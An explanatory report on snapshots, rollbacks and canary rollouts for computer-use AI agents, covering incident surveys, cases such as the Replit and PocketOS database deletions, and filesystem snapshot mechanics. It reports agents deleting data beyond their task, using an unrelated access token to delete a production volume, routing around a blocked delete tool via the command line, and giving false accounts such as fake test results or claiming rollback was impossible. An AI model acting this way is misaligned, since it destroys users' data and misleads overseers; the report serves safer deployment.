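# Snapshot, rollback and canary practices for deploying computer-use agents

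## What are snapshots, rollbacks and canary rollouts?

Snapshots, rollbacks and canary rollouts limit the harm that a bad change does to a computer system. A snapshot is a saved state of a file tree, a disk or a whole machine. A rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state or an earlier version. In a canary rollout, operators apply a change to a small share of machines, users or tasks first, and extend it to more only if measurements stay acceptable. System operators developed all three techniques before AI models could use a computer, mainly to cope with failed updates and human error. The same techniques now apply to computer-use agents, which are AI models that operate a computer through its screen, keyboard, files or command line to carry out a task.

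### A computer-use agent at work

A model only takes in text and images and produces output. A second program, the harness, turns that output into action on the machine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two interact. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request to use one of them. The harness runs the call and returns the result, and the model issues the next call. A session can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

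Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up the project folder and update the charting program. The agent lists the folder's contents, moves old drafts into an archive and deletes what look like temporary files. It then runs a package manager, a tool that installs and updates software, to fetch the new version. The new version needs a restart, so the agent closes and reopens the program. It looks up the release notes in a browser where the user is logged in to several sites. Finally, it posts on the team's online task board that the job is finished.

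That small errand touches files, installed software, the memory of running programs, a browser session with its tabs and logins, and data on a remote service. Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026), whose *TClone* system copies and restores live desktops, add credentials, system settings and local services to the list, and note that one bad action can damage several of these at once. An agent often inherits all its user's privileges, so a mistake can do damage well outside the project folder. On tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, Huang and colleagues found that an agent on an ordinary machine could reach more than 100,000 files and over 400 system calls (requests that a program can make to the operating system), but used only roughly a quarter of the calls and a tiny fraction of the files.

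### Why prevention leaves a need for recovery

Agents have already wiped drives and erased personal documents, and the usual safeguards are meant to stop such actions beforehand. One is the approval prompt, which shows the user a command and runs it only if they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, but users get into the habit of approving them and stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

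Anthropic had a research vendor slip one clearly dangerous command into the prompts of each of 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and let 116 through. The testers worked in a study environment, so people may be more careful when their own files are at risk.

A sandbox instead restricts what commands can reach. The sandbox in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* blocks changes outside the agent's working directory but permits them inside it, so the agent can still change the drafts in the example, which are inside. The program update may well need to write outside the directory, and Zhong and colleagues found that when a sandbox blocks legitimate work of this kind, many harnesses offer to run the command again without the sandbox. Some harmful actions will get past both safeguards, and someone then has to repair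 the machine.

### Snapshots, backups and checkpoints

*Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes snapshots from backups, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In its usage, a snapshot stores only the data that has changed relative to a base, usually the live data itself. This makes a snapshot small and quick to take, but often useless if the base is lost. A backup is a copy on another set of storage devices, some of which may be offline, so it survives the loss of the original.

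Time Machine, the backup program on Apple's Mac computers, makes both snapshots and backups. It saves a snapshot of the startup disk about once an hour and keeps it for 24 hours (Apple, *About Time Machine local snapshots*). Snapshots are stored on the same disk as the original files, while backups go to a separate disk (Apple, *About Time Machine local snapshots on Mac*). If an agent deletes the wrong drafts, the last hourly snapshot can restore them even when the backup disk is elsewhere. But if the startup disk fails, the snapshots are lost along with the drafts, which can then be restored only from the backup disk.

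A checkpoint is a return point that an agent's harness or runtime records. It may include files, the conversation between user and agent, or both. Claude Code, for example, records one at every user prompt, and the user can later restore either or both. Anthropic warns that these checkpoints cover only edits made with the agent's own file-editing tools. Restoring one does not undo changes the agent made with move and delete commands on the command line. For lasting history, Anthropic tells users to keep using version control software such as Git, which records successive versions of a project.

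### The recovery boundary

The recovery boundary of a snapshot or checkpoint is the set of state it restores; everything outside stays as it is. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents' work and found three common boundaries. The narrowest covers the agent's workflow. For example, LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, saves the messages, intermediate results and pending steps, but not the user's files. The second covers the project's files, which Cline, a coding agent, saves in a hidden version history and can restore with or without the record of the task. The third covers the machine the agent runs on. E2B, a service that runs agents in isolated cloud machines, saves the machine's whole file system and memory, including running programs.

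If the agent had done the example task under each of the three, a return to the state before the task would have these results:

| What the agent changed | Workflow only (LangGraph) | Project files (Cline) | Whole machine (E2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts in the project folder | Stays changed | Restored | Restored |
| The installed charting program | Stays changed | Stays changed | Restored |
| Unsaved work in the running program | Stays lost | Stays lost | Restored |
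| Browser tabs and cookies on the machine | Stay changed | Stay changed | Restored |
| The note on the online task board | Stays posted | Stays posted | Stays posted |

Wu and colleagues formalize this idea. They treat an agent system as a set of components, P₁ to Pₙ, such as the conversation, the project's files or a running tool, each with its own state. A checkpoint covers some subset K of them. On rollback, every component in K returns to its saved state, while a component outside K may keep its current state, restart, or be restored from another source. A rollback can therefore leave a machine with parts that date from different moments. The outside world, W, stays as it is at the moment of the rollback even when K includes every component, which is why the last row of the table is the same in every column.

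### Rollback and compensation

The note on the task board is an external effect, a change outside the recovery boundary. The usual remedy is compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one without restoring the earlier state exactly. Deleting the note is compensation, but colleagues may already have read it. Refunding a payment is also compensation, and the customer's bank statement will show both the charge and the refund.

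Rollback needs a saved state and control over where the data is stored. Compensation needs no saved state, but the other party's system has to offer a suitable opposite action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) states this requirement strictly: every operation that an agent has performed on an external system since the checkpoint must have an inverse operation that restores the external state. Its design requires an explicit compensating step for each action with side effects. The paper also acknowledges that some actions, such as sending an email, have no inverse.

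Research on long-running agents has given little attention to either remedy. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory, state and governance in such agents, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

### Restoring the machine and replacing the agent

"Roll it back" can mean undoing what an agent did to a machine, such as deleting drafts or updating a program, or returning the agent itself to an earlier version of its model, instructions and tools. If a new version of the agent has started to mistake drafts for temporary files, restoring the folder from a snapshot recovers the drafts, but the agent could make the same mistake in another folder until the operator returns it to the previous version. After a bad release, an operator may well need to do both, because reverting the agent doesn't recover the drafts it has already deleted.

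Snapshots serve the first purpose. Canary rollouts mainly serve the second, by exposing a fault in a new version before many people depend on it. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried underground to warn them of dangerous gas. Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. The part of the service that receives the change is the canary, and the rest is the control. The operator needs a way to deploy the change to part of the service, a way to evaluate the result, and a release process that acts on the evaluation. The chapter applies the method to configuration and data as well as code. For an agent, that would include rewritten instructions or a new tool.

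In an example from Google, a faulty version of a web service fails 20% of requests. Releasing it to only 5% of traffic reduces the overall failure rate from 20% to 1%. For an agent service that handles 10,000 tasks a day, a canary of that size would spoil 100 tasks on the first day, compared with 2,000 for a full release. This comparison assumes that operators take about as long to detect and reverse the fault in both cases. Because a 1% overall failure rate is easy to overlook on a chart of total traffic, the operator compares the canary's failure rate with the control's. If the two are far apart, the operator pauses the rollout and returns the canary group to the old version.

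A failed request to a web service usually has no lasting effect. But an agent may delete a folder, and withdrawing the faulty version doesn't restore the folder. The people whose tasks were among those 100 spoiled ones therefore need snapshots of their own.

A gradual release is a canary in Google's sense only if the wider release depends on a comparison between users who have the change and users who do not. Anthropic gave a different reason for a gradual release in August 2026. It made its automated check the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code, but left it optional at first for large organisations so that administrators had time to review the change.

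The uses of these techniques also overlap. An agent that has to update a program on 200 office computers can update five first and check that they still work. This is a canary rollout of the agent's action, rather than of a change to the agent itself.

### Recovery point and recovery time

Two standard measures describe how good a recovery has to be, and both appear in NIST's 2010 contingency planning guide for US federal agencies. The recovery point objective is how much recent work an organisation can tolerate losing, measured as time before the accident. Meeting it depends mostly on how often someone saves the state. The recovery time objective is how long a system can stay unavailable before the effects become unacceptable, and meeting it depends mostly on how fast someone can restore the saved state.

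Suppose a machine saves a snapshot every hour, on the hour. At 10:50 the agent deletes a folder of drafts, and the user notices at 11:20. The 11:00 snapshot doesn't contain the folder, so the user restores the folder from the 10:00 snapshot, which takes 15 minutes. By 11:35, when the drafts are back, the user has lost the 50 minutes of edits made between 10:00 and 10:50 and has been without the folder for 45 minutes. This meets a recovery point objective of one hour but misses a recovery time objective of 30 minutes, because the user took half an hour to notice the deletion.

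The choice of what to restore matters too. If the user had restored the whole disk to its 10:00 state, that would have erased all 80 minutes of work done on the machine up to 11:20 and missed the one-hour objective.

Tighter objectives call for more frequent snapshots. Chandramouli and Hibbard write that an organisation that can lose no more than five minutes of data must take a snapshot at least every five minutes. They add that it must also keep enough snapshots, so an organisation that needs hourly copies for 48 hours has to check that two days' worth exist. Faster recovery also costs more. NIST contrasts a simple tape backup, which is cheap and slow, with a much more expensive mirrored system that can take over at once, and advises planners to look for the point where the cost of downtime and the cost of recovery balance.

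Clock time is a rough measure of the work lost in a rollback, because an agent can run many commands in five minutes. Several agent systems therefore create return points at particular events. Cline saves the project after each file change or terminal command, and Hermes, a general-purpose agent, saves it just before a file change or a command it recognises as destructive, as Wu and colleagues describe. With these return points, lost work is easier to count in actions than in minutes.

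## What damage have agents done to real machines, and how much could be undone?

The broadest evidence comes from Zhong and colleagues, who collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and then designed YoloFS, a filesystem that can undo an agent's changes. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses, including Claude Code (97 reports), OpenAI's Codex (61) and Cursor (37). Most of the reports (205) are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

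They classed 158 reports as incidents (confirmed harm), 49 as exploits (a demonstrated attack) and 83 as weaknesses (a flaw with no demonstrated impact). The results on damage and recovery cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, and each result excludes reports that lacked the relevant detail.

The researchers labelled 100 of the 290 reports by hand and drew up definitions. An AI agent then labelled all 290. The researchers used its answers to cross-check the first 100 and as a first draft for the other 190, which they reviewed, refining the definitions as they went. Because they started from the agent's answers for about two-thirds of the reports, they may have leaned towards them.

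### Overwritten, deleted and leaked files

Overwriting was the most common harm, at 44% of cases. Agents replaced source code with placeholders, emptied files, or substituted generated data for real data. Deletion made up 39%, including cases where agents wiped a whole drive or a home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files. The remaining 17% were leaks of secrets such as access keys, and restoring a snapshot can't undo a leak.

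In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). One agent installing a tool server corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, and the user lost every server configuration and access token in it. Another agent, trying to fix a missing header (a file that a program needs to compile), removed the entire set of compiling tools. A checkpoint limited to the project's files, like Cline's, would not have covered this kind of damage.

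Agents rarely noticed what they had done. Where a report recorded the agent's reaction, 68% carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% acknowledged the harm and apologised, and 11% gave false accounts, including fake test results and made-up recovery steps. Users noticed more often, with 83% spotting the harm at once and 10% later. In the remaining 8%, the victim stayed unaware and a security researcher reported the problem, typically a silent theft of credentials. An undo command that relies on the agent noticing its own mistake would therefore have gone unused in most of these cases.

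### How much came back

Where the outcome was clear, 31% of cases were easy to reverse, such as by retrieving the last version from Git. Another 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring from backups. The remaining 40% were not fully recoverable. Users lost all the affected data in 23% of cases, such as personal files with no backup, and part of it in 17%, such as work not yet committed (saved as a version) in Git. More frequent snapshots would probably have helped most with these partial losses, because many of those users had only an older copy.

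### Causes

Zhong and colleagues found that the harness contributed to 218 of the 290 reports (75%), the model to 168 (58%) and the user to 105 (36%). Many reports had more than one of these causes.

| Source of the fault | Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Action did not match the request | 130 | The agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive |
| Model | Instructions ignored or lost | 56 | The harness condensed a long session and dropped the user's instruction |
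| Model | Instructions planted by an attacker | 21 | The agent leaked secrets after reading a web page |
| Harness | Safeguard failed | 147 | The harness blocked its own delete tool, so the agent used the command line |
| Harness | Fixed rules, too loose or too strict | 130 | A user switched off delete protection to clear duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project |
| User | Automatic approval | 80 | The user had turned on "YOLO mode", which runs everything without asking |
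| User | Prompt did not show the effect | 31 | A routine-looking setup command could run any code inside the script |

Some agents deleted data because of errors as small as a single character. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the command line treats a tilde as shorthand for that directory. In another report, faulty quotation marks caused a command to wipe an entire drive.

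Such errors are hard to detect from the text of a command, and 52 reports involved filters designed to do that. A filter that blocks "rm", the usual delete command, can still miss "unlink", "find -delete" or a line of Python that deletes files. Hermes's automatic checkpoints presumably miss some destructive commands for the same reason. Cline saves after every command, so it doesn't need to identify the destructive ones.

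### What public reports cannot show

The study gives no rate of harm per task. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble over the same two years, so the 158 confirmed incidents could reflect a common problem or a very rare one. The 97 reports about Claude Code also don't show that it is more dangerous than Cursor, because it may have more users, or more users who file public bug reports.

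The shares are also skewed, probably in more than one direction. People who quickly restore a file from Git have little reason to write about it, so easy recoveries likely make up more than 31% of cases. Victims can't report harm they never noticed, so the 83% figure for harm noticed at once looks too high. Companies may keep their worst losses private. Of the 207 cases, 49 are demonstrated attacks, which may well inflate the share of leaks.

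The reports end in March 2026. Models have improved since then, but the deletions have continued. Tom's Hardware describes cases from August 2026 in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* and *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

### A survey of companies

Surveys partly avoid this problem because they also reach people who had no reason to complain. In *The Kore.ai Agent Productivity Index 2026* (2026), which Wu and colleagues cite, 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action. Kore.ai, which sells software for building and governing agents, commissioned the survey from the polling firm Propeller Insights. It covered 408 technology leaders in the United States in May 2026, all of whom were running agents in production.

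Kore.ai has published two versions of the same survey result. According to the press release, *New Kore.ai Survey* (2026), 79% of respondents have had to reverse an action taken by an agent. According to the report, 79% of consequential autonomous actions needed manual reversal, and a later company article, *Are your AI agents production-ready?* (2026), repeats that wording. The press release is more believable because the second claim is far stronger and a poll that counts managers, not actions, is a poor basis for it.

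The press release also gives the company size as 2,000 or more employees, while the report lists 1,001 to 5,000. The stated margin of error of 3 percentage points would require a random sample of nearly 1,100 people. With 408 people, the margin would be almost 5 points.

At best, this means most of these companies have reversed an agent's action at least once, over an unstated period. Some of those reversals may have been corrected decisions or payments rather than restored files. The respondents also estimated how long full recovery from an agent failure took, with 24% answering under an hour, 46% one to four hours, and 30% more than four hours.

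### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that hosts software built with AI, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent deleted it during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software (danilchenko, *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*).

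Lemkin posted at the time that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which sells booking and payment software to car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment (a separate setup for testing) when it encountered a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated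 file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also permitted deletions. The agent deleted the production volume with a single request that took nine seconds.

By Crane's account, Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so the deletion erased them too, and the newest copy he could use was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy and began reconstructing the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything else.

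Railway gives a different account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Abdelwahab writes that the company recovered the database and the customer has all its data again. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion request had also made the customer's backups look unavailable on the dashboard.

Crane announced on Sunday 26 April that the data was back, and he credited Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with restoring it within 30 minutes of finding out, as Leib reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Cooper gave the same figure, counted from when he and Crane connected. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete.

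Differences in timing and access explain much of the conflict. Crane wrote on the Saturday about the copies he could reach, and Railway held another that neither he nor the agent could reach. It is unclear whether the ordinary backups were gone or only hidden, but Railway has since added a delay before backups are deleted, which suggests that the request did more than hide them. The recovery also took longer than the 30 minutes suggests. Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, yet the full data came back about two days later.

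Early accounts of such incidents tend to go uncorrected. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, still lists all backups as deleted and the data loss as significant. Anyone who classified the case from that entry would count it as a permanent loss.

Other Railway customers could not count on the same recovery. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban reported on the company's forum, in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), deleting the wrong production volume with the same type of request, and asked whether any infrastructure backup existed. An employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and nobody in the thread mentioned the disaster backups. Railway already had a 48-hour grace period for deletions from the dashboard, and extended it to requests like the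 agent's after the PocketOS deletion.

The grace period applies only when a whole volume is deleted. A later customer, docrocket-mad, lost the contents of a database to a command run inside it, which left the volume intact (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The customer asked for the same treatment as PocketOS, whose agent had deleted the whole volume, but was told on the forum that Railway could not reverse such a command unless the customer had made backups.

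### Family photos on a Mac

Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted her photos, Futurism reported. According to the software company Docker, he had given it permission to delete only temporary Office files. The agent used terminal commands that bypass the Mac's Trash to remove a folder with 15 years of family pictures, somewhere between 15,000 and 27,000 files. Davidov got them back because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days and that period had not run out.

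### 48,000 project files, September 2026

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. TechRadar reports in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* that the post has since disappeared. Antipov notes in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026) that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

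InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes an agent working on a project that analysed historical data on stock options. The developer had told the agent to make and test its fixes on a copy, called the mirror, and to leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the mirror. The existing script could not update it in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. But the mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The script followed them into the real project and deleted the files there. The script logged 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were files belonging to the mirror.

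The developer used Git, but its local history was in a folder inside the project, and the script damaged that too. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents. No remote repository had an up-to-date copy, and Antipov mentions no recovered files. Claude Code's built-in sandbox might have kept the script from affecting files outside the mirror, but it runs on Windows only with an added Linux layer.

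Undelete software is a weak fallback in such a case. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, describes another user whose files disappeared over four minutes while an agent's deletion script ran in the background. The files were on a solid-state drive, which can erase data soon after the operating system marks it as unused. The user's recovery programs still listed the file names but found only zeros where the data had been.

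## How do disk and machine snapshots work, and what do they leave out?

A snapshot stops the filesystem, the part of the operating system that organises files, from freeing the space a deleted file used, so the old data can still be recovered. Without a snapshot, the filesystem marks that space as free, which is why undelete software often fails.

### Copy-on-write on a file of four blocks

A filesystem stores a file's contents in blocks, which are small sections of the disk, and keeps metadata that includes each file's name and a list of its blocks. ZFS, Btrfs and Apple's APFS, which have built-in snapshots, use copy-on-write. When a program changes part of a file, the filesystem writes the new data to an unused block and updates the list to point there. The old block keeps its contents, and the old and new versions of the file share all the blocks that did not change.

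Suppose a document fills blocks 1 to 4 and the user takes a snapshot. An agent then overwrites block 3 and later deletes the document, and the user restores the snapshot.

| Step | Blocks of the live file | Blocks of the file in the snapshot | Blocks in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the snapshot | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No snapshot yet | 4 |
| The user takes a snapshot | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| The agent overwrites the third block | 1, 2, 5, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
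| The agent deletes the file | None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| The user restores the snapshot | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |

Block 5 held the agent's edit. No snapshot included that block, so the filesystem freed it when the agent deleted the file, and the user lost the edit.

Taking a snapshot is nearly instant because the filesystem copies metadata but no file contents. APFS copies the metadata of the whole volume (a section of a disk with its own filesystem), according to The Eclectic Light Company's *snapshots* (2026), an explainer for Mac users. Btrfs copies less because its metadata forms a tree whose root leads to every file's records, and a snapshot needs only a second root that leads to the same records. *Subvolumes*, a page of the Btrfs documentation, adds that the filesystem must first write any recent changes still in memory to disk, which can take some time.

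Sharing blocks also means that deleting a file may free almost no space. Oracle's *Overview of ZFS Snapshots* explains that a snapshot continues to refer to the old data, so ZFS cannot free it. In the example, deleting the four-block document frees only block 5. An agent that deletes 50 GB of old files to make room on a full disk might find the disk still full and go on to delete more. To recover the space, someone has to delete the snapshot, which takes longer than creating it because the filesystem has to find the blocks that nothing else uses.

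The disk holds only one copy of blocks 1, 2 and 4, even when two versions of the file depend on them. A bad sector there would damage both the live file and the snapshot, according to the Btrfs documentation. Careless use of dd, a tool that can write straight to a disk, would do the same, because the write bypasses the filesystem that would otherwise put the new data elsewhere. Copy-on-write therefore protects against an agent that deletes or overwrites files through the filesystem, but not against one that writes to the raw disk.

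### What each kind of snapshot captures

| Kind | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ZFS snapshot | One dataset, with or without the datasets inside it | Other datasets, memory |
| Btrfs snapshot | One subvolume | Any subvolume inside it, memory |
| APFS snapshot | One whole volume | Other volumes, memory |
| Windows shadow copy | One or more whole volumes | Memory, some temporary files |
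| OverlayFS layer | Changes made through the overlay | Changes made by another route, memory |
| Virtual-machine snapshot without memory | The machine's disks and configuration | Memory |
| Virtual-machine snapshot with memory | Disks, memory and running programs | Everything outside the machine |
| CRIU checkpoint | A group of running programs and their memory | The contents of files |

ZFS datasets and Btrfs subvolumes look like ordinary folders, but each can have its own snapshots, so an administrator can give an agent's project its own dataset. ZFS can also snapshot a dataset and all the datasets inside it at the same moment. Btrfs cannot, and a subvolume inside another one appears in the snapshot as an empty folder. If a project folder is a separate subvolume, a snapshot of the home directory won't contain the project's files. ZFS and APFS snapshots are read-only, but Btrfs snapshots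 are writable by default, so an agent that can reach one may be able to change it.

APFS snapshots always cover a whole volume. macOS lets only apps with special permission from Apple create them, mainly backup programs, so a Mac user has to use one of these apps to take a snapshot just before an agent starts. Duplicating the project folder is simpler. According to Apple's developer guide, APFS makes the duplicate a clone, which shares unchanged blocks with the original and takes up no extra space at first. But the clone is an ordinary folder, so the agent could delete it too.

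The Windows Volume Shadow Copy Service (VSS) coordinates snapshots called shadow copies. Microsoft's *Volume Shadow Copy Service (VSS)* also calls the built-in method copy-on-write, but here Windows copies the old data to a separate storage area before overwriting it. When the agent overwrites block 3 of the document, Windows saves the old block first, then allows the write. It reconstructs the earlier state by combining the saved blocks with the unchanged ones. Shadow copies cover whole volumes but omit paging files, which Windows uses as extra memory, and an application can mark other files for exclusion.

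OverlayFS, a part of Linux, combines two folder trees into one view. The lower tree stays as it is, and all changes go to the upper one. When a program first opens a lower file for writing, OverlayFS copies the entire file to the upper tree, as Brown explains in *Overlay Filesystem*. Changing one block of a four-block document therefore copies all four. If the agent deletes a lower file, OverlayFS hides it by adding a marker, called a whiteout, to the upper tree. Discarding the upper tree undoes everything at once, so nobody has to take a snapshot beforehand. Several agents can share a lower tree if each has its own upper tree. But if an agent can reach the lower tree by another path, it can still change the originals.

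A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software. The host computer can save its disks from outside, whichever filesystem they use. A restore point on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, stores the machine's configuration and all its managed disks at one moment, but not its memory. Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines, offers "production checkpoints" that also leave out memory, according to CloudBerry Lab's *Application-Consistent Backups*. A machine restored from either has to start up again, with no programs open. A snapshot that includes memory, like those of E2B, brings back running programs where they left off.

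CRIU, a Linux tool, saves running programs without saving the whole machine. It records a process tree (a program and all the programs it has started), along with their memory and a list of the files they have open. The contents of those files need a separate snapshot. Huang and colleagues note that tools like CRIU were designed for moving containers (isolated groups of programs) between machines and do not support complex live desktop sessions. An agent that works through windows and menus also depends on the display, the clipboard and the browser's tabs.

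### A database caught in the middle of a write

Programs keep writing data during a snapshot, so the snapshot may catch a change half-finished. For example, a car rental firm's database might move a booking from Monday to Tuesday by deleting the Monday entry and then adding a Tuesday one. A snapshot taken between those two steps would be missing the booking.

Many databases can repair this because they write each change to a log before they touch the main data. When the database starts from the restored files, it checks the log. If the log contains the whole change, the database completes it and the booking is on Tuesday. If it contains only part of the change, the database discards that part and the booking stays on Monday, so the customer has exactly one booking either way.

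Microsoft's *Shadow Copies and Shadow Copy Sets* calls a snapshot of this kind crash-consistent, because the disk looks as it would after a catastrophic shutdown. The documentation for the PostgreSQL database treats recovery from such a snapshot as routine, provided the snapshot includes the log. If the log and the data are on different filesystems, their snapshots must be exactly simultaneous, which some systems can't do. ZFS can if both are in datasets under the same parent. On Btrfs, a snapshot of the parent subvolume leaves out a log that has its own subvolume.

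A program without such a log can't repair its files. If the snapshot catches a text editor halfway through saving a document, the restored document may be incomplete or corrupted. Microsoft expects the files of most word processors and editors to be crash-consistent.

An application-consistent snapshot avoids the problem because programs prepare for the snapshot. On Windows, a backup program requests a shadow copy, and VSS notifies the applications that support VSS. A database then completes its open transactions and writes the data it holds in memory to disk. The applications stop writing for up to 60 seconds, and VSS freezes the filesystem for at most 10 of those seconds while it creates the shadow copy. If either step takes too long, VSS can abandon the attempt, and the backup program has to try again.

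Linux has no equivalent that works for every application. According to Microsoft's *An overview of Azure VM backup*, administrators of Linux machines have to write their own scripts to prepare each application. Without them, Azure normally makes a file-system-consistent backup, which captures all files at the same moment but leaves each application to repair its own data. Azure's crash-consistent backups capture less because they miss any data that had not yet reached the disk. By contrast, OpenZFS's *zfs-snapshot* specifies that a ZFS snapshot includes every change that programs had finished handing to the operating system.

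Pausing every database before each of an agent's commands would be disruptive, so snapshots taken that often will usually be crash-consistent. That is good enough for a database whose log is in the same snapshot, but riskier for a document that another program is saving.

### Rolling back too much or too little

A rollback discards the user's own work since the snapshot along with the agent's damage. On ZFS, it removes every change made to the dataset since then, according to the OpenZFS manual page *zfs-rollback* (2025).

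Rolling back a whole Linux system also reverts its databases and log files, and the logs may be the best record of what the agent did. The Btrfs documentation suggests putting such data in separate subvolumes, so that a system rollback doesn't change it. However, system snapshots then no longer protect the databases, which need separate snapshots.

On shared storage, a rollback can affect other people's data. Companies often divide a large storage system into units called LUNs, each of which may hold several volumes. Microsoft warns that restoring a single volume by resynchronising its LUN also reverts every other volume on that LUN.

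A snapshot of the project folder alone avoids these losses but misses damage elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues point out that agents often have good reasons to work outside the project. Programs read settings from the user's home directory, package managers write to shared system folders, and many users spread one task over several directories.

It is often better to take a wide snapshot and restore only a few files from it. ZFS makes each snapshot available in a hidden folder, from which the user can copy back a single file. *The Z File System (ZFS)*, a chapter of the FreeBSD operating system's handbook, also describes the `zfs diff` command, which lists every file added, deleted, changed or renamed since a snapshot. The list doesn't show who made each change, so the user still has to separate the agent's changes from their own.

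ZFS also can't do a full rollback to a snapshot while newer ones exist. Suppose it takes snapshots at 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00, and the user discovers at 11:20 that an agent damaged some files at 9:30. Only the 9:00 snapshot has the undamaged files, so to roll back, the user would have to destroy the 10:00 and 11:00 snapshots, which contain two hours of other work. ZFS rejects such a rollback by default, but its error message names the option that forces the deletion, and an agent attempting its own repair might use it.

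A ZFS rollback destroys any snapshots more recent than the one being restored. FreeBSD advises users to take a snapshot of the current state before a rollback, so that they can move back and forth between the two, but this doesn't work as written because the rollback would destroy the new snapshot. It is safer to use a clone, which is a writable dataset that starts with the contents of a snapshot. The user can clone the 9:00 snapshot, take the undamaged files from the clone, and leave the live dataset and the later snapshots as they are.

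A ZFS rollback doesn't restore datasets nested inside the one being rolled back, even if a single command took snapshots of them all. The user has to roll back each dataset separately. If they forget one, the machine ends up with files from two different times.

### A document, a shell setting and a running program

Suppose an agent on a Linux machine edits a report in the project folder. It then changes where the shell (the program that runs typed commands) looks for other programs by adding a line to a settings file in the user's home directory. Finally, it starts a web server to preview the report and leaves the server running. The user has a snapshot from just before the agent began and wants to undo all three changes.

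| What the user restores | Report | Shell setting | Web server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of the project folder | Restored | Stays changed | Keeps running |
| Snapshot of the home directory or whole volume | Restored | Restored | Keeps running unless the machine restarts |
| OverlayFS, by discarding the upper tree over the home directory | Restored | Restored | Keeps running unless the machine restarts |
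| Virtual machine without memory | Restored | Restored | Stopped |
| Virtual machine with memory | Restored | Restored | Stopped |
| CRIU checkpoint alone | Stays changed | Stays changed | Stopped only if someone ends it |

Restoring either kind of virtual-machine snapshot stops the server. If the snapshot doesn't include memory, all the user's programs also close and the user has to reopen them. If it does, the programs that were open before the task reappear as they were, but without anything the user has typed into them since.

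Some services for agents combine a disk snapshot with a restart. Sprites, which provides Linux environments, saves the files, installed packages, settings and databases on disk, but not the contents of memory. Restoring a checkpoint restarts the environment and ends active sessions, according to Sprites' *Checkpoints*. This would restore the report and the shell setting but stop the web server. Programs registered as services before the checkpoint would start again, but programs started by hand would not.

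CRIU can restore a terminal window that was open before the task, with the old shell setting still in its memory. But the agent's line stays in the settings file on disk, so the next terminal the user opens will have the new setting. Restoring the home directory corrects the file, but a terminal opened after the agent's change keeps the new setting until the user closes it.

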